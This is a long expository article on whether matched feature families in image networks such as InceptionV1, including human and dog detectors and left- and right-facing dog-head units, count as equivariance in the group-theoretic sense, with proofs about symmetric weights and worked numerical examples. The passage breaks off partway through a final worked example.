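# Do matched feature families count as equivariance when no group of transformations relates them?

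## Equivariance, feature families and the disputed cases

A function is equivariant when transforming the input and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function first and then transforming the output. The idea belongs to group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Machine-learning researchers borrowed it to describe image-recognition networks whose internal activity moves when the picture moves. In December 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI extended the word, in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, to sets of artificial neurons that look like versions of one another. Some of these sets correspond to an ordinary transformation of the picture, such as a rotation. Others do not. For example, a network can have very similar detectors for a human feature and its dog counterpart, although no rotation, flip or shift turns a photograph of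 a person into a photograph of a dog. Whether "equivariance" is the right word for such sets depends on how much of the definition has to hold and on what the transformations act on.

### Units, features and circuits

A convolutional neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer consists of channels, and the network applies each channel at every position in the image, which yields a grid of numbers. A unit is one such channel (or, in a network without convolutions, one neuron), and the number at a position is the unit's activation there. To compute an activation, the network multiplies the activations in a small window of the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, then adds up the products and a constant. If the sum is negative, the network replaces it with zero, a step called ReLU. In a 5×5 convolution, 25 weights connect each earlier unit to each later one, one for each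 relative position. Activity of the earlier unit at a given position raises the later unit's activation if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what a given unit will respond to.

Most of the examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 with around 10,000 units. It learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, into categories. About a hundred of those categories are kinds of dog, which partly explains why so many units respond to dog heads, snouts and fur. The first five layers, ending with mixed3b, contain 1,056 units. Researchers know these layers best because only a few steps of computation separate them from the pixels.

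The terms for describing what the units do come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an earlier essay by an overlapping team. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a number that depends on the input. In practice, this is the activation of a unit or of a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in one layer. A feature is meaningful if it responds to some property of the image that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. A feature family is a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. The essay doesn't specify what counts as "the same thing", and the team sorted InceptionV1's units into families by hand, partly for convenience.

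A unit does not always correspond to a single feature. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no evident common property. The usual explanation is that the network has more features to represent than units, so it spreads features over combinations of units. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, reports that for this reason interpretability researchers no longer favour analysing single neurons. They now tend to use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activations down into a sum of a few directions at a time. The 2020 claims about families are mostly about units, and in places it matters whether they also hold for directions.

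### Groups, actions and equivariance

A group is a set of transformations that contains the identity (the transformation that changes nothing), the inverse of each member and every composition of members. The rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. So do the identity and the horizontal flip, since flipping twice restores the picture. The rotations by 0° and 90° alone do not form a group, because two 90° rotations make a 180° rotation, which is not in the set, and nothing in the set undoes a 90° rotation.

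A group action is a rule by which each member of a group transforms the elements of a set. The identity must leave every element unchanged, and applying two members in turn must have the same effect as applying their composition. One group can act on several sets. For example, a quarter-turn can act on square images by rotating them, and on lists of four numbers by moving the last number to the front. Four such moves restore the list, just as four quarter-turns restore the image. An action never loses information, because every member of the group has an inverse that undoes its effect.

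Now take a function *f* and a group that acts both on its inputs and on its outputs. The function is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every member g of the group and every input x. The dot on the left is the action on inputs and the dot on the right is the action on outputs, and the two can look quite different. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates the equation with the centroid of a handwritten digit. If the centroid of a "6" lies at the point (3, 2) and the digit moves five pixels to the right, the new centroid lies at (8, 2), and one can get there by recomputing it from the moved digit or by moving the old point. (Some authors write "covariance" for the same property.) Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change at all when the input changes. The area of the digit, measured in inked pixels, is invariant under the same shift. InceptionV1 has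 units that come close to this, such as a dog-head detector whose activation is high whichever way the head faces.

The equation alone is a weaker condition than it looks. If *f* never gives two different inputs the same output, one can define g·f(x) as f(g·x), which makes *f* equivariant by construction for any group that acts on the inputs. Claims that a network is equivariant have content because researchers restrict how the group can act on the outputs. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) assumes a linear action, in which each transformation of the image multiplies the activations by a matrix that does not depend on the image. Feature families require a stricter condition, that the action only reorders the units.

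### Two clear cases

Translation in a convolutional layer is the textbook example. Write x(p) for the value of the image at position p, and w(q) for the weight at relative position q. Leaving out the constant and the ReLU, a unit's activation at p is the sum of w(q)·x(p + q) over all q in the window. Shifting the image by t means replacing x(p) with x(p − t), so the activation at p becomes

Σ w(q)·x(p + q − t),

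which is exactly the old activation at position p − t. The grid of activations has moved by t, like the image. The constant and the ReLU are the same at every position and do not disturb this. The group consists of all whole-pixel shifts in two directions, and it acts in the same way on images and on activations. The result follows from the architecture, because the network uses the same weights everywhere. Olah and colleagues set aside pooling and striding, operations that thin out the grid, so that a one-pixel shift of the image no longer corresponds to a whole step in the output.

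Engineers have since built other symmetries into networks. Gorton credits Cohen and Welling with extending the construction to arbitrary groups in 2016. Gorton also credits Lenc and Vedaldi with finding evidence in 2015 that networks can become equivariant without being designed to. They compared a network's activations for transformed and untransformed images and looked for linear maps between them. Such evidence concerns a whole layer and doesn't show which features carry the symmetry.

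Ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in its own preferred orientation. Olah and colleagues pair them with the group of ten rotations by multiples of 36° (Z₁₀), and define *f* as the function that maps a position in the image to the list of the ten activations there. A rotation turns the image around that position and reorders the list. Suppose the units are numbered in order of orientation, and a certain curve gives unit 3 an activation of 8 and units 2 and 4 an activation of 2 each. After a turn of 36°, unit 4 should have an activation of 8 and units 3 and 5 an activation of 2, so the same values move one place along the list. The list of ten is equivariant, while the activation of any single unit just rises and falls as the image turns.

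Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, checked this by taking images that strongly activated one unit, rotating them and recording the other units' responses. Each unit's response formed a bell curve around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's activation faded, the next one's rose. The team also drew artificial curves in many orientations and radii, which pushed activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. But a plot of all ten units' responses by angle has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, so the preferred orientations are not evenly spaced at 36°, and a 36° turn cannot map every unit exactly onto its neighbour. Olah and colleagues accordingly say that the family satisfies the definition "at least approximately".

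Cammarata and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to "double curve" units in mixed3b, which respond to two quite different orientations and help to cover the missing angles. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same layer and found more curve features, spread over several units, that fill some of the gaps. The family is therefore more complete as a set of directions in activation space than as a set of units. The additional features also make the family's size less certain, so the choice of ten rotations is less certain too.

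A family need not have a separate feature for every transformation in the group. A straight line looks the same after a half-turn, so line detectors repeat after 180°, while curve detectors repeat after 360°. Gorton recovered this difference automatically in mixed3b by training a variant of the sparse autoencoder on the network's responses to each image in 16 rotations, with and without mirroring. These families still fit the definition of equivariance because the group acts on the images, even though some of its transformations leave a particular feature unchanged.

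### The disputed cases

Besides rotation, Olah and colleagues describe families whose members differ in size, in hue, or in both hue and orientation. They also describe mirrored pairs, which become common in the middle layers as rotated copies become rarer. The cases that may not count as equivariance come later in their list.

| Case | The versions | Place in the 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| Dog heads | Facing left; facing right | Among the horizontal flips |
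| Snout length | Short-snouted; long-snouted version of the same head feature | Among the "miscellaneous" forms |
| Human and dog | A human version and a dog version of one feature | Among the "miscellaneous" forms |
| Camera perspective | Versions of a feature for different viewpoints, in a network that learned from Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes | Among the "miscellaneous" forms |
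| Missing member | A family in which one transformed copy does not exist | In the introduction, as a departure from the definition |

The left- and right-facing dog head units look like the safest case of equivariance, since a horizontal flip is a transformation of images. Whether flipping an image swaps the two units' activations is still an open question. The units sit at the end of two mirrored pathways that run through several layers, and small differences between the pathways could arise at any layer.

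Another pair of units in InceptionV1 is easy to confuse with the human and dog case. Both units are for a person beside an animal, one with the person on the left and the other with the person on the right. Olah and colleagues count these as a horizontal flip, and flipping the photograph does exchange the two arrangements. A category swap instead keeps the layout and replaces the person with a dog.

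Olah and colleagues promise "examples of equivariance that don't map exactly to the group theory definition of equivariance", and name three ways this can happen. A family may have "holes" where a transformed unit is missing, the transformations may have "a weaker structure than a group", or the transformations may not correspond to a simple action on the image. Apart from the holes, they do not say which examples belong to which category, so it is not clear whether snout length, for example, is supposed to lack a group, a simple action or both. They also assume from the start that the exceptions count as equivariance, since they introduce them as examples of it.

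The article's other claim comes later and covers fewer cases. The article concedes that the classical notion of equivariance may not cover variations in snout length, human and dog versions, or camera perspective, but adds that they "do seem to essentially be the same thing". This brief, hedged remark does not apply to the left- and right-facing heads, which the article treats as ordinary flip equivariance, or to families with holes. The article reports a rotation experiment for the curve detectors, but for the miscellaneous cases it shows pictures of the units and reports no comparable test. It also doesn't specify in what respect the cases are the same, though it goes on to trace equivariant behaviour in general to a symmetry in the weights.

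### Two questions to keep apart

Whether the word "equivariance" applies to a matched pair depends on how the word is defined and on how the units behave. The match's usefulness to someone who wants to understand the network is a separate question, which depends on how much work it saves and what errors it may cause. Olah and colleagues compare a feature family to a function that a compiler has copied into many places in a program. A reader who recognises the copies only has to understand the function once. They warn, however, that one unit "may be wired up slightly differently", in which case a reader who relies on this shortcut would miss the difference.

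The answers can differ in both directions. A human detector and a dog detector might meet no clause of the definition and still have such similar wiring that an analyst who has worked out one has little left to work out about the other. Conversely, as Olah and colleagues point out, a network can be equivariant without containing any matched units, because the action on the activations may mix many units. Erdogan and Lucic, for example, fitted matrices to predict how a layer's activations change when an image of simple shapes undergoes quarter-turns and flips. In three different kinds of network, the matrices accounted for more than 97% of the variance. That result does not pair one unit with another, and by itself it would not spare an analyst from studying the units one by one.

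There are five possible positions on what to call equivariance. The strict view reserves the term for families whose members are related by a group acting on the images. A more permissive view includes any family whose members share the same wiring pattern in their weights. A third position keeps the full definition but lets the group act on something other than pixels, such as the scene in front of the camera or the words that describe it. A fourth keeps the equation but replaces the group with a structure that requires less, such as one in which some transformations have no inverse. The fifth treats equivariance as a matter of degree and measures it, although *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) notes that each existing measure has drawbacks, such as relying on ad hoc decisions or suiting only certain transformations and kinds of data.

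## The strict view: a group must act on the images

On the strict view, a feature family is equivariant only if a group acts on the images, the same group acts on the family's activations, and the network commutes with these actions. Nobody seems to have argued for this view in print against the usage of Olah and colleagues (2020), who give the group-theoretic definition before departing from it. In *Flopping for FLOPs*, Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) design networks that satisfy the definition exactly, and they cite the 2020 article as evidence that ordinary networks learn to satisfy it approximately. The case for the strict view therefore rests on the definition and on the conclusions it allows that a resemblance between two units does not.

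### What the full definition allows

A group action must respect composition, so a few measurements determine many others. For example, one group in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) combines shifts with the four rotations by multiples of 90° and a mirrored version of each. Knowing how the activations change under one quarter-turn and one mirroring is enough to work out the changes for all eight. This reasoning fails if composition is not respected. *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* (Cohen and Welling, 2014) gives the example of two 180° rotations about the same axis that no longer cancel out.

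Inverses add further constraints. Mirroring a picture twice restores it, so if a matrix A describes how a layer's activations change when someone mirrors the picture, A² must be the identity, as Bökman and colleagues infer. One can therefore rewrite the activations as quantities that mirroring either leaves unchanged or reverses in sign. For example, if mirroring swaps the activations of two units from 8 and 2 to 2 and 8, their sum stays at 10 and their difference goes from 6 to −6.

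The equation also predicts responses to untested images. Cohen and Welling point out that if an equivariant network maps two images to the same output, it must also map their transformed versions to the same output. For example, if a mirror-equivariant layer gives the same output for two left-facing spaniels, it must also give the same output for their mirror images. If the right-facing unit only resembles the left-facing one, its responses to those mirror images may well differ.

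The weights are also constrained. Suppose that exchanging the partners in every matched pair of one layer always exchanges the partners in the next layer. Comparing the two sides of the equation weight by weight, as *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) does, shows that the weight from unit n to unit m must equal the weight from n's partner to m's partner. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) gives the version for mirroring in a convolutional layer, where the grid of weights between two units must be the mirror image of the grid between their partners. An analyst who knows the weights into a left-facing head unit would then know the weights into the right-facing one.

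Engineers build this constraint into networks. In Cohen and Welling's networks, training adjusts one filter (the set of weights that defines a unit), and the network computes the rotated or mirrored copies from it, so training cannot change one copy without changing the others. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) reports a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that a network is group equivariant if and only if it has a convolutional structure.

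Cohen and Welling tested their design on randomly rotated handwritten digits. A network with quarter-turns built in misclassified 2.28% of the test images, against 5.03% for an ordinary network with about as many parameters and 3.98% for the best earlier method. A variant that merged the four orientations after every layer, keeping only rotation-invariant features, had an error of 3.21%. This fits their argument that invariant features lose the information needed to tell whether an object's parts are arranged correctly. The design can also help when the data are not symmetric. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which objects usually stand upright, building in rotations and mirroring cut one network's error from 9.45% to 6.46%.

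Bökman and colleagues use the group to save computation. They sort each layer's features into those that mirroring leaves unchanged and those whose sign it reverses. Every weight between the two kinds must be zero, because an output that stays the same cannot depend linearly on an input that changes sign. This halves the arithmetic in the linear layers. Their version of ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, classified 82.6% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, the same as the standard version, with 30.3 instead of 60.0 billion operations per picture. Smaller networks lost accuracy, in one case falling from 79.4% to 74.9%. The comparison is rough because the team trained each network only once, with settings that other researchers had chosen for the standard versions. Still, the group determines which weights are zero before training, and a resemblance between units would not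 have justified setting them to zero.

These inferences apply to a layer's units only if the definition holds at that layer. Bökman and Kahl show that a whole network can be equivariant while one of its layers is not. In their smallest example, the first layer uses only the first of two inputs and the second layer multiplies the result by zero. The output is always zero, so exchanging the inputs does not change it, but the first layer is not equivariant to the exchange. In a less artificial case they describe, some important feature occurs in both orientations in every picture. A network then needs a detector for only one orientation, and it can give the right answer for every such picture, and the same answer when the picture is mirrored, without containing a matched pair of units.

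Bökman and Kahl show that if every layer of a ReLU network is equivariant with a linear action, each transformation can only reorder the units and multiply them by fixed positive factors. ReLU treats each unit separately, so mixing units before it differs from mixing them afterwards. For example, 1 and −1 add up to 0, but after ReLU they become 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Exact equivariance therefore requires units that correspond to one another, which is close to the idea of a feature family. Corresponding units can still differ harmlessly in strength, so a right-facing unit that always responded twice as strongly as its left-facing partner would qualify.

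### Three tests for a feature family

Applied to a feature family, the definition yields three tests.

- **Image test.** A group acts on the images. Each transformation assigns an image to every image, and one can specify it without consulting the network.
- **Activation test.** The same group acts on the family's activations by reordering the units, up to fixed positive factors, and moving the positions in the grid where necessary.
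- **Commuting test.** For every transformation and every image, transforming the image changes the activations in exactly the way that the action on activations prescribes.

Without the clause about not consulting the network, one could search for pictures whose activations happen to be exchanged versions of each other, call them transformed copies, and so guarantee that a family passes. Even with the clause, passing is not always informative. Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos (2017) point out in *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing* that a constant function is equivariant to every group that permutes its inputs and outputs. They therefore define a stricter notion, unique equivariance, which requires a function to be equivariant to a given group and to no larger one.

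The commuting test is the hardest to pass, because a single image can show that a feature family fails it. No finite number of images can prove that the family passes, but exactly symmetric weights in all the layers below would.

| Case | Transformation | Image test | Activation test | Commuting test | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left- and right-facing heads | Mirroring the picture | Pass, exactly | Pass | Open | Equivariant if the activations match |
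| Left- and right-facing heads | Turning the head in space | Fail: the picture omits the unseen side | Depends on which turns count | Does not arise | Not equivariant |
| Camera perspective | Moving the camera | Fail, except for flat scenes | Depends on which movements count | Does not arise | Not equivariant |
| Snout length | Lengthening the snout | Fail: no inverse at the ends of the range | Fail: the long-snouted unit has no successor | Does not arise | Not equivariant |
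| Missing member | Rotating the picture, with one of ten units absent | Pass, apart from resampling | Fail | Does not arise | Not equivariant |
| Human and dog | Category swap | Fail: no such function on images | Pass: exchanging the units is a group of order two | Does not arise | Not equivariant |

### Mirroring a picture and turning a head

Mirroring a picture w pixels wide moves the pixel in column c to column w + 1 − c. As Bökman and Kahl note, this only permutes the pixels, so it works on every picture and loses no information. Mirroring and the identity form a group of order two. The left- and right-facing heads therefore pass the image test, and calling them "non-group" is wrong if the transformation is mirroring the image.

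Cohen and Welling worked with quarter-turns and mirrorings, which map the square pixel grid onto itself. These meet the group requirement better than the rotations that relate curve detectors, the standard example of a feature family that fits the definition. A rotation by 36° moves most pixels to places between grid points, so software has to blend neighbouring values, and ten such rotations in a row do not restore the picture exactly.

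Mirroring the image acts on the activations by swapping the two units' grids and mirroring each grid, because a head on the left side of the picture ends up on the right. Doing this twice restores the original activations. The same reasoning covers the two units for a person beside an animal.

The commuting test is the only one left, and the definition allows a learned family to pass it. Cohen and Welling observe that if an ordinary network learns rotated copies of a filter, the stack of copies is equivariant even though the individual copies are not. For the heads to pass, each layer down to the pixels would need mirrored copies. Bökman and Kahl trained a small network to give the same answer for a picture and its mirror image, and found that each first-layer filter was nearly symmetric or had a nearly exact mirrored copy. When they instead just added mirrored pictures to the training data,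 the copies matched less closely. The first-layer result is encouraging, but InceptionV1's head units are many layers higher, where small mismatches from each layer can add up.

Turning the animal's head is different because it does not define a function on images. Two dogs can look alike from the left even if one has a dark patch on its right cheek. Their photographs in left profile can be identical, but the photographs differ after both dogs turn their heads to show the right cheek. No function can give two results for the same input. Cohen and Welling (2014) make the general point that no action of three-dimensional motions on images can agree with the way a camera projects a scene, because a motion can bring new structures into view. The motions form a group and act on scenes, but the strict view requires an action on images.

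Mirroring a picture of a dog and turning the dog itself are easy to confuse because they sometimes produce nearly the same picture. If a dog's head has identical left and right sides and the camera sees it in exact profile, turning it by 180° gives the same outline as mirroring it. But a head that points 30° to the left of the camera needs a turn of 60° to reach its mirror position, so no single rotation matches mirroring for all heads. Mirroring also reverses the background, the lighting and any writing in the picture, whereas turning the dog leaves them unchanged. Experiments with flipped photographs and with photographs of the same dog from both sides would therefore test different claims, and a head unit could do well in one and badly in the other.

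Changes in camera perspective fail the image test for the same reason, since moving the camera is equivalent to moving the whole scene the opposite way. The move may reveal something that was behind a wall and therefore missing from the first photograph. Cohen and Welling note that a group of projective transformations does act on the image plane if the scene is flat, but that real scenes are not flat.

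### Ends and gaps

Lengthening a snout does not necessarily reveal anything new, and software could conceivably stretch the snout in a photograph. But snouts have a limited range of lengths. Suppose there are five lengths and the transformation adds one step. Lengths 1 to 4 become 2 to 5, but there is no length 6 for length 5 to become. If it stays at 5, then lengths 4 and 5 both end up at 5, and no inverse can separate them. If it wraps round to 1, the transformation shortens the longest snouts. Removing the upper limit would restore the inverses, but only by including snouts that no dog has and, eventually, snouts that do not fit in the picture.

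The same problem appears in the activations. With one short-snouted and one long-snouted unit, lengthening the snout moves activity from the short unit to the long one, but there is no third unit for the long one's activity to move to. A different transformation could swap short and long, turning length 1 into 5, 2 into 4 and so on. Applying it twice would restore the original lengths, but it isn't lengthening, and it would need a way to stretch and compress real photographs without losing detail.

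When a family is missing a member, the problem lies in the units rather than the images. In a full set of ten curve detectors spaced evenly at 36°, rotating the image by 36° should pass each unit's activation to the next. If one detector is removed, one activation has no unit to go to, and another unit has no predecessor to supply its new value. The family could still satisfy a weaker claim, equivariance to a smaller group, since a function that is equivariant to a group is also equivariant to all its subgroups. But with one gap, the only subgroup that works is the identity alone, because every other rotation in the set moves the gap. Removing every second detector would preserve more of the symmetry, because the remaining five would still match under rotations by 72°.

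A feature can be spread over several units, like those Gorton found in the gaps of the curve family. A family could therefore fail the activation test if its members are defined as individual units, but pass if they are defined as directions.

### Exchanging the human and the dog

A group relates the human unit and the dog unit. Exchanging their activations twice restores them, so the exchange and the identity form a group of order two, with the same structure as the group for mirroring. However, no function on images corresponds to the exchange.

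The group could act on the images by leaving every image unchanged, which is technically an action. The equation would then require that swapping the two activations never changes them. The two units would have to be equally active in every image, so they could not detect different things.

A more substantial function would have to turn each photograph of a dog into a particular photograph of a person, and turn that photograph back into the original dog. But a picture of a terrier does not determine the face, age or clothes of the person who should replace it, nor does a picture of a person determine a breed. Image-editing software can fill in a plausible choice, but applying it twice will produce a dog that is rarely the original one. Swapping pictures according to an arbitrary list that pairs every dog picture with a human picture would be a group action. However, there is no reason to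 expect the network to commute with it, since the dog unit's activation for each dog would have to equal the human unit's activation for whichever person the list assigned.

Part of the network can still have this symmetry in the full sense. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove that a single layer with a strictly increasing activation function is equivariant to a group of permutations exactly when its weights have the matching symmetry. ReLU is not strictly increasing, but symmetric weights still guarantee equivariance with it because it is applied to every unit in the same way. So if a layer's weights stay the same when human and dog features are swapped in both its input and its output, the layer is equivariant to that swap. The swap then acts on the previous layer's activations instead of on the image.

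This result extends to the pixels only if the exchange at each layer's output is also the exchange at the next layer's input. This fails at the layer where human and dog features first separate. If the inputs there are curves, textures and colours that have no human or dog versions, there is nothing to exchange on the input side, so the rule for weights would require the human unit and the dog unit to have identical weights, making them the same detector. Mirrored units avoid this problem because mirroring also moves the pixels, so even the first layer has inputs to exchange.

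## The view from the weights: the same wiring pattern is enough

The strict view starts from how units respond when the image changes, whereas Olah and colleagues start from the connections between units. They describe the matching behaviour as "a reflection of a deeper symmetry that exists in the weights". On this account, two units match if the network connects them in the same way to other units that also match. This condition concerns only connections, so a human detector and a dog detector could meet it even though no function on images exchanges people and dogs.

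### The rule for weights

Write T for the pairing that sends each unit to its match, and W(a→b) for the weight from unit a to unit b. The rule is

W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)).

Suppose a unit for left-facing snouts excites the left-facing head unit with a weight of 0.4 and inhibits the right-facing head unit with a weight of −0.2. The unit for right-facing snouts must then excite the right-facing head unit with a weight of 0.4 and inhibit the left-facing one with a weight of −0.2. The rule only requires each connection to have the same weight as its counterpart, and does not relate the 0.4 to the −0.2.

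Olah and colleagues introduce the rule as a generalisation of convolution, in which T is a shift. Replacing the shift with a rotation or another transformation gives the general rule for networks designed to be equivariant. They add that ordinary trained networks follow it "at least approximately".

The rule is a plausible reading of their remark that human and dog versions are essentially the same thing as rotated copies, because they discuss weights right after it. They do not, however, propose the rule as a definition of equivariance. They also call equivariance a "circuit motif". The term comes from systems biology, where a motif is a pattern that recurs across networks of interacting genes or nerve cells. Two circuits share a motif if their connections have the same arrangement, even if their features have nothing else in common.

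### Rotated weights

The simplest equivariant circuits in InceptionV1 build oriented units from inputs that have no orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred areas on the other, and each prefers its own orientation. Their main inputs are two directions in the previous layer's activations, one for fine detail and one for its absence. Rotating the image changes only the positions of these inputs, so T moves only the outputs. Two detectors therefore differ in where their positive and negative weights are within the window. Olah and colleagues show that the same pattern of weights rotates from one detector to the next. For rotations, then, the rule has to include positions, and the grid of weights between T(a) and T(b) must be a rotated version of the grid between a and b.

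The reverse also occurs. Several colour-contrast units, each responding to green on one side and purple on the other in a different orientation, feed a unit that has no orientation and responds to a green centre surrounded by purple. Olah and colleagues point out that the weights form the same pattern as before, with inputs and outputs exchanged.

In other circuits, the input and output features both have an orientation. Olah and colleagues take four early and four late curve detectors, each set in steps of 90°. The early detector with the same orientation as a late detector excites it, and the one with the opposite orientation inhibits it. From one late detector to the next, these roles move to different early detectors and the grid of weights rotates. The team chose these eight units for their clean weights and even spacing, so this favourable example does not show how closely the whole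 family follows the rule.

The team also trained a network in which half the units were designed to follow the rule, each with 16 rotated copies, and the other half were rotation-invariant. It learned curve detectors, boundary detectors and fur-direction detectors much like those in InceptionV1. Its accuracy was very poor, which the team attributed to a lack of tuning. This supports the idea that the rule captures something about naturally occurring rotated families. It is not evidence about human and dog units, because the designers specified the rotations in advance and nobody has an equivalent specification for a transformation from people to dogs.

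### The two dog-head pathways

The left- and right-facing dog-head units belong to a longer circuit that Olah and colleagues trace across four layers of InceptionV1 in *Zoom In*. For three layers, the circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. Units in each pathway excite later units in the same pathway and inhibit those in the other. Both pathways then excite units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

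Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The network detects the two cases separately, and a later unit responds to either. They found this surprising because a single unit could achieve the same invariance more crudely, by responding to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

A small calculation shows what the inhibition adds. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at some position. Suppose the left unit has activation ReLU(L − R), the right unit has activation ReLU(R − L), and the final unit adds the two.

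| Evidence | Left unit | Right unit | Final unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 5, R = 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| L = 1, R = 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| L = 5, R = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping L and R swaps the two middle units and leaves the final unit unchanged. Equal evidence for both directions cancels out, so Olah and colleagues say that the circuit has some properties of XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. InceptionV1 has many more inputs and unequal weights, so its final unit need not fall to zero in the third case. Two dogs in different parts of a picture also don't necessarily suppress each other, because each connection covers only a small window.

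The weights also have a spatial arrangement. The circuit's units for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the side where it should be, which is one side of the window for the left-facing unit and the other side for the right-facing unit. At the final step, the regions in which a head excites the pose-invariant unit extend from the centre in opposite directions for the two orientations. Heads on either side of a point can therefore excite the unit at that point if their snouts meet there. So at each of these steps, exchanging the units goes together with mirroring the grids of weights.

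Olah and colleagues present the circuit through pictures of the weights and do not report how closely the two pathways agree. They also mention more direct routes from parts of a head to the later head units that bypass both pathways. Those connections would have to be symmetric too, but the pictures of the two pathways do not show them. The team planned to test its account by editing the weights. Testing how the units respond to mirrored photographs would provide separate evidence.

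### Why symmetric weights make a layer equivariant

Neither article proves that the weight rule produces equivariance. The proof below was derived independently, although Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove a more general theorem for strictly monotonic activation functions.

Let h be the list of activations in one hidden layer and h′ the list in the next. With the weights in a matrix W and the constants in a list b,

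h′ = ReLU(Wh + b).

Let P be the permutation that exchanges matched units in the first layer, and Q the permutation that exchanges matched units in the second. Assume that

WP = QW and Qb = b.

The first equation is the rule for weights in matrix form. According to the second, matched units in the later layer have the same constant. Now exchange the units in the first layer, so that Ph replaces h. The next layer's activations become

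ReLU(WPh + b) = ReLU(QWh + Qb) = ReLU(Q(Wh + b)) = Q·ReLU(Wh + b) = Qh′.

The first step uses the two assumptions, and the second factors out Q. The third works because ReLU acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before or after applying it gives the same result. Permuting h by P therefore permutes h′ by Q.

If each exchange undoes itself, the exchange and the identity form a group of order two. This group acts on h through P and on h′ through Q, and the layer commutes with the two actions. A category swap can therefore satisfy the full definition of equivariance between two hidden layers, with a hidden layer's activations in place of images, although it still fails the strict view's image test.

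The condition on the constants is easy to overlook because diagrams of circuits usually show only weights. If the human unit has a constant of −1 and the dog unit a constant of −3, the same weighted sum of 5 gives activations of 4 and 2. *Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons* (2020) imposes the same condition on layers designed to be equivariant. Cohen and Welling likewise allow only one constant for each set of rotated or mirrored copies.

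### What mirroring adds

For an image flip, the positions have to change as well as the units. Write σ for the mirroring of positions, w(n→m, q) for the weight from unit n to unit m at relative position q, and h_n(p) for the activation of n at position p. Suppose the previous layer's matched units have exchanged their grids of activations and each grid is now mirrored. Unit T(n) then has the activation at p that n used to have at σp. To find the new activation of T(m) at p, one adds up

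w(T(n)→T(m), q) · h_n(σp + σq)

over all n and q, and then includes the constant and applies ReLU. If w(T(n)→T(m), q) = w(n→m, σq), this is the same sum that previously gave m its activation at σp. The later units therefore exchange their grids too, and each grid is mirrored. This is the mirrored-kernel condition of Bökman and Kahl.

The derivation also shows how to tell a flip from a category swap in the weights. A flip requires the grid between two units to be the mirror image of the grid between their partners. A category swap leaves positions alone, so the grid between two human units must equal the grid between the matching dog units at every position. Bökman and Kahl note that when the input and output units are each their own partner under a flip, the grid between them must be left-right symmetric.

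Many layers in InceptionV1 first combine the incoming units into a smaller number of channels, apply ReLU, and then perform the 3×3 or 5×5 convolution. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together for their pictures, and acknowledge that this ignores the ReLU in between. The multiplied weights can be symmetric even when the layer is not. Suppose a layer has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one intermediate channel that computes x₁ − x₂, and two outputs that multiply this channel by 1 and −1. The multiplied weights are (1, −1) for the first output and (−1, 1) for the second, so exchanging the inputs appears to exchange the outputs. But with ReLU applied to both the intermediate channel and the outputs, inputs of 3 and 1 give outputs of 2 and 0, while inputs of 1 and 3 give 0 and 0 instead of 0 and 2. The proof covers such a layer only if the intermediate channels also have partners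 and both sets of weights follow the rule.

Averaged weights provide some broader evidence for mirroring. If every grid in a layer has its mirror image elsewhere in the same layer, the average of all the grids must be left-right symmetric. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, computed these averages for several kinds of convolutional network. In the inner layers of networks that classify images, the averages tended to be symmetric about their centres. An untrained network did not have this symmetry, and randomly mirroring the training pictures strengthened it. In ResNet-type networks, the symmetry dropped sharply at some layers that skip positions, which the team attributes to the network padding edges unevenly with zeros.

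This evidence is consistent with mirrored pairs being widespread but doesn't prove that they are. Three one-row grids with weights (3, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2) have the symmetric average (1, 0, 1), although none of them is the mirror image of another. The team's score also averages over rotations and several kinds of reflection, so it isn't specific to left and right. It can't detect a category swap, because a swap requires grids to equal each other but doesn't constrain their average.

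### A person beside an animal

InceptionV1's two units for a person beside an animal let us compare a flip and a category swap in one circuit. Olah and colleagues report that human detectors in the previous layer excite each unit on the side where the person should be and inhibit it on the other side. Other inputs, mainly dog detectors, inhibit it on the person's side and excite it on the animal's side. A dog in the person's place therefore inhibits the unit, as does a second person in the dog's place.

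The following worked example is an independent illustration with simplified weights, not a measurement of InceptionV1. Reduce the window to two positions, left and right, and the inputs to one human detector H and one dog detector D. Let H_left be the human detector's activation on the left, and so on. Call the unit for a person on the left A and the unit for a person on the right B, and give them weights of +1 and −1:

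A = ReLU(H_left − H_right − D_left + D_right)

B = ReLU(−H_left + H_right + D_left − D_right)

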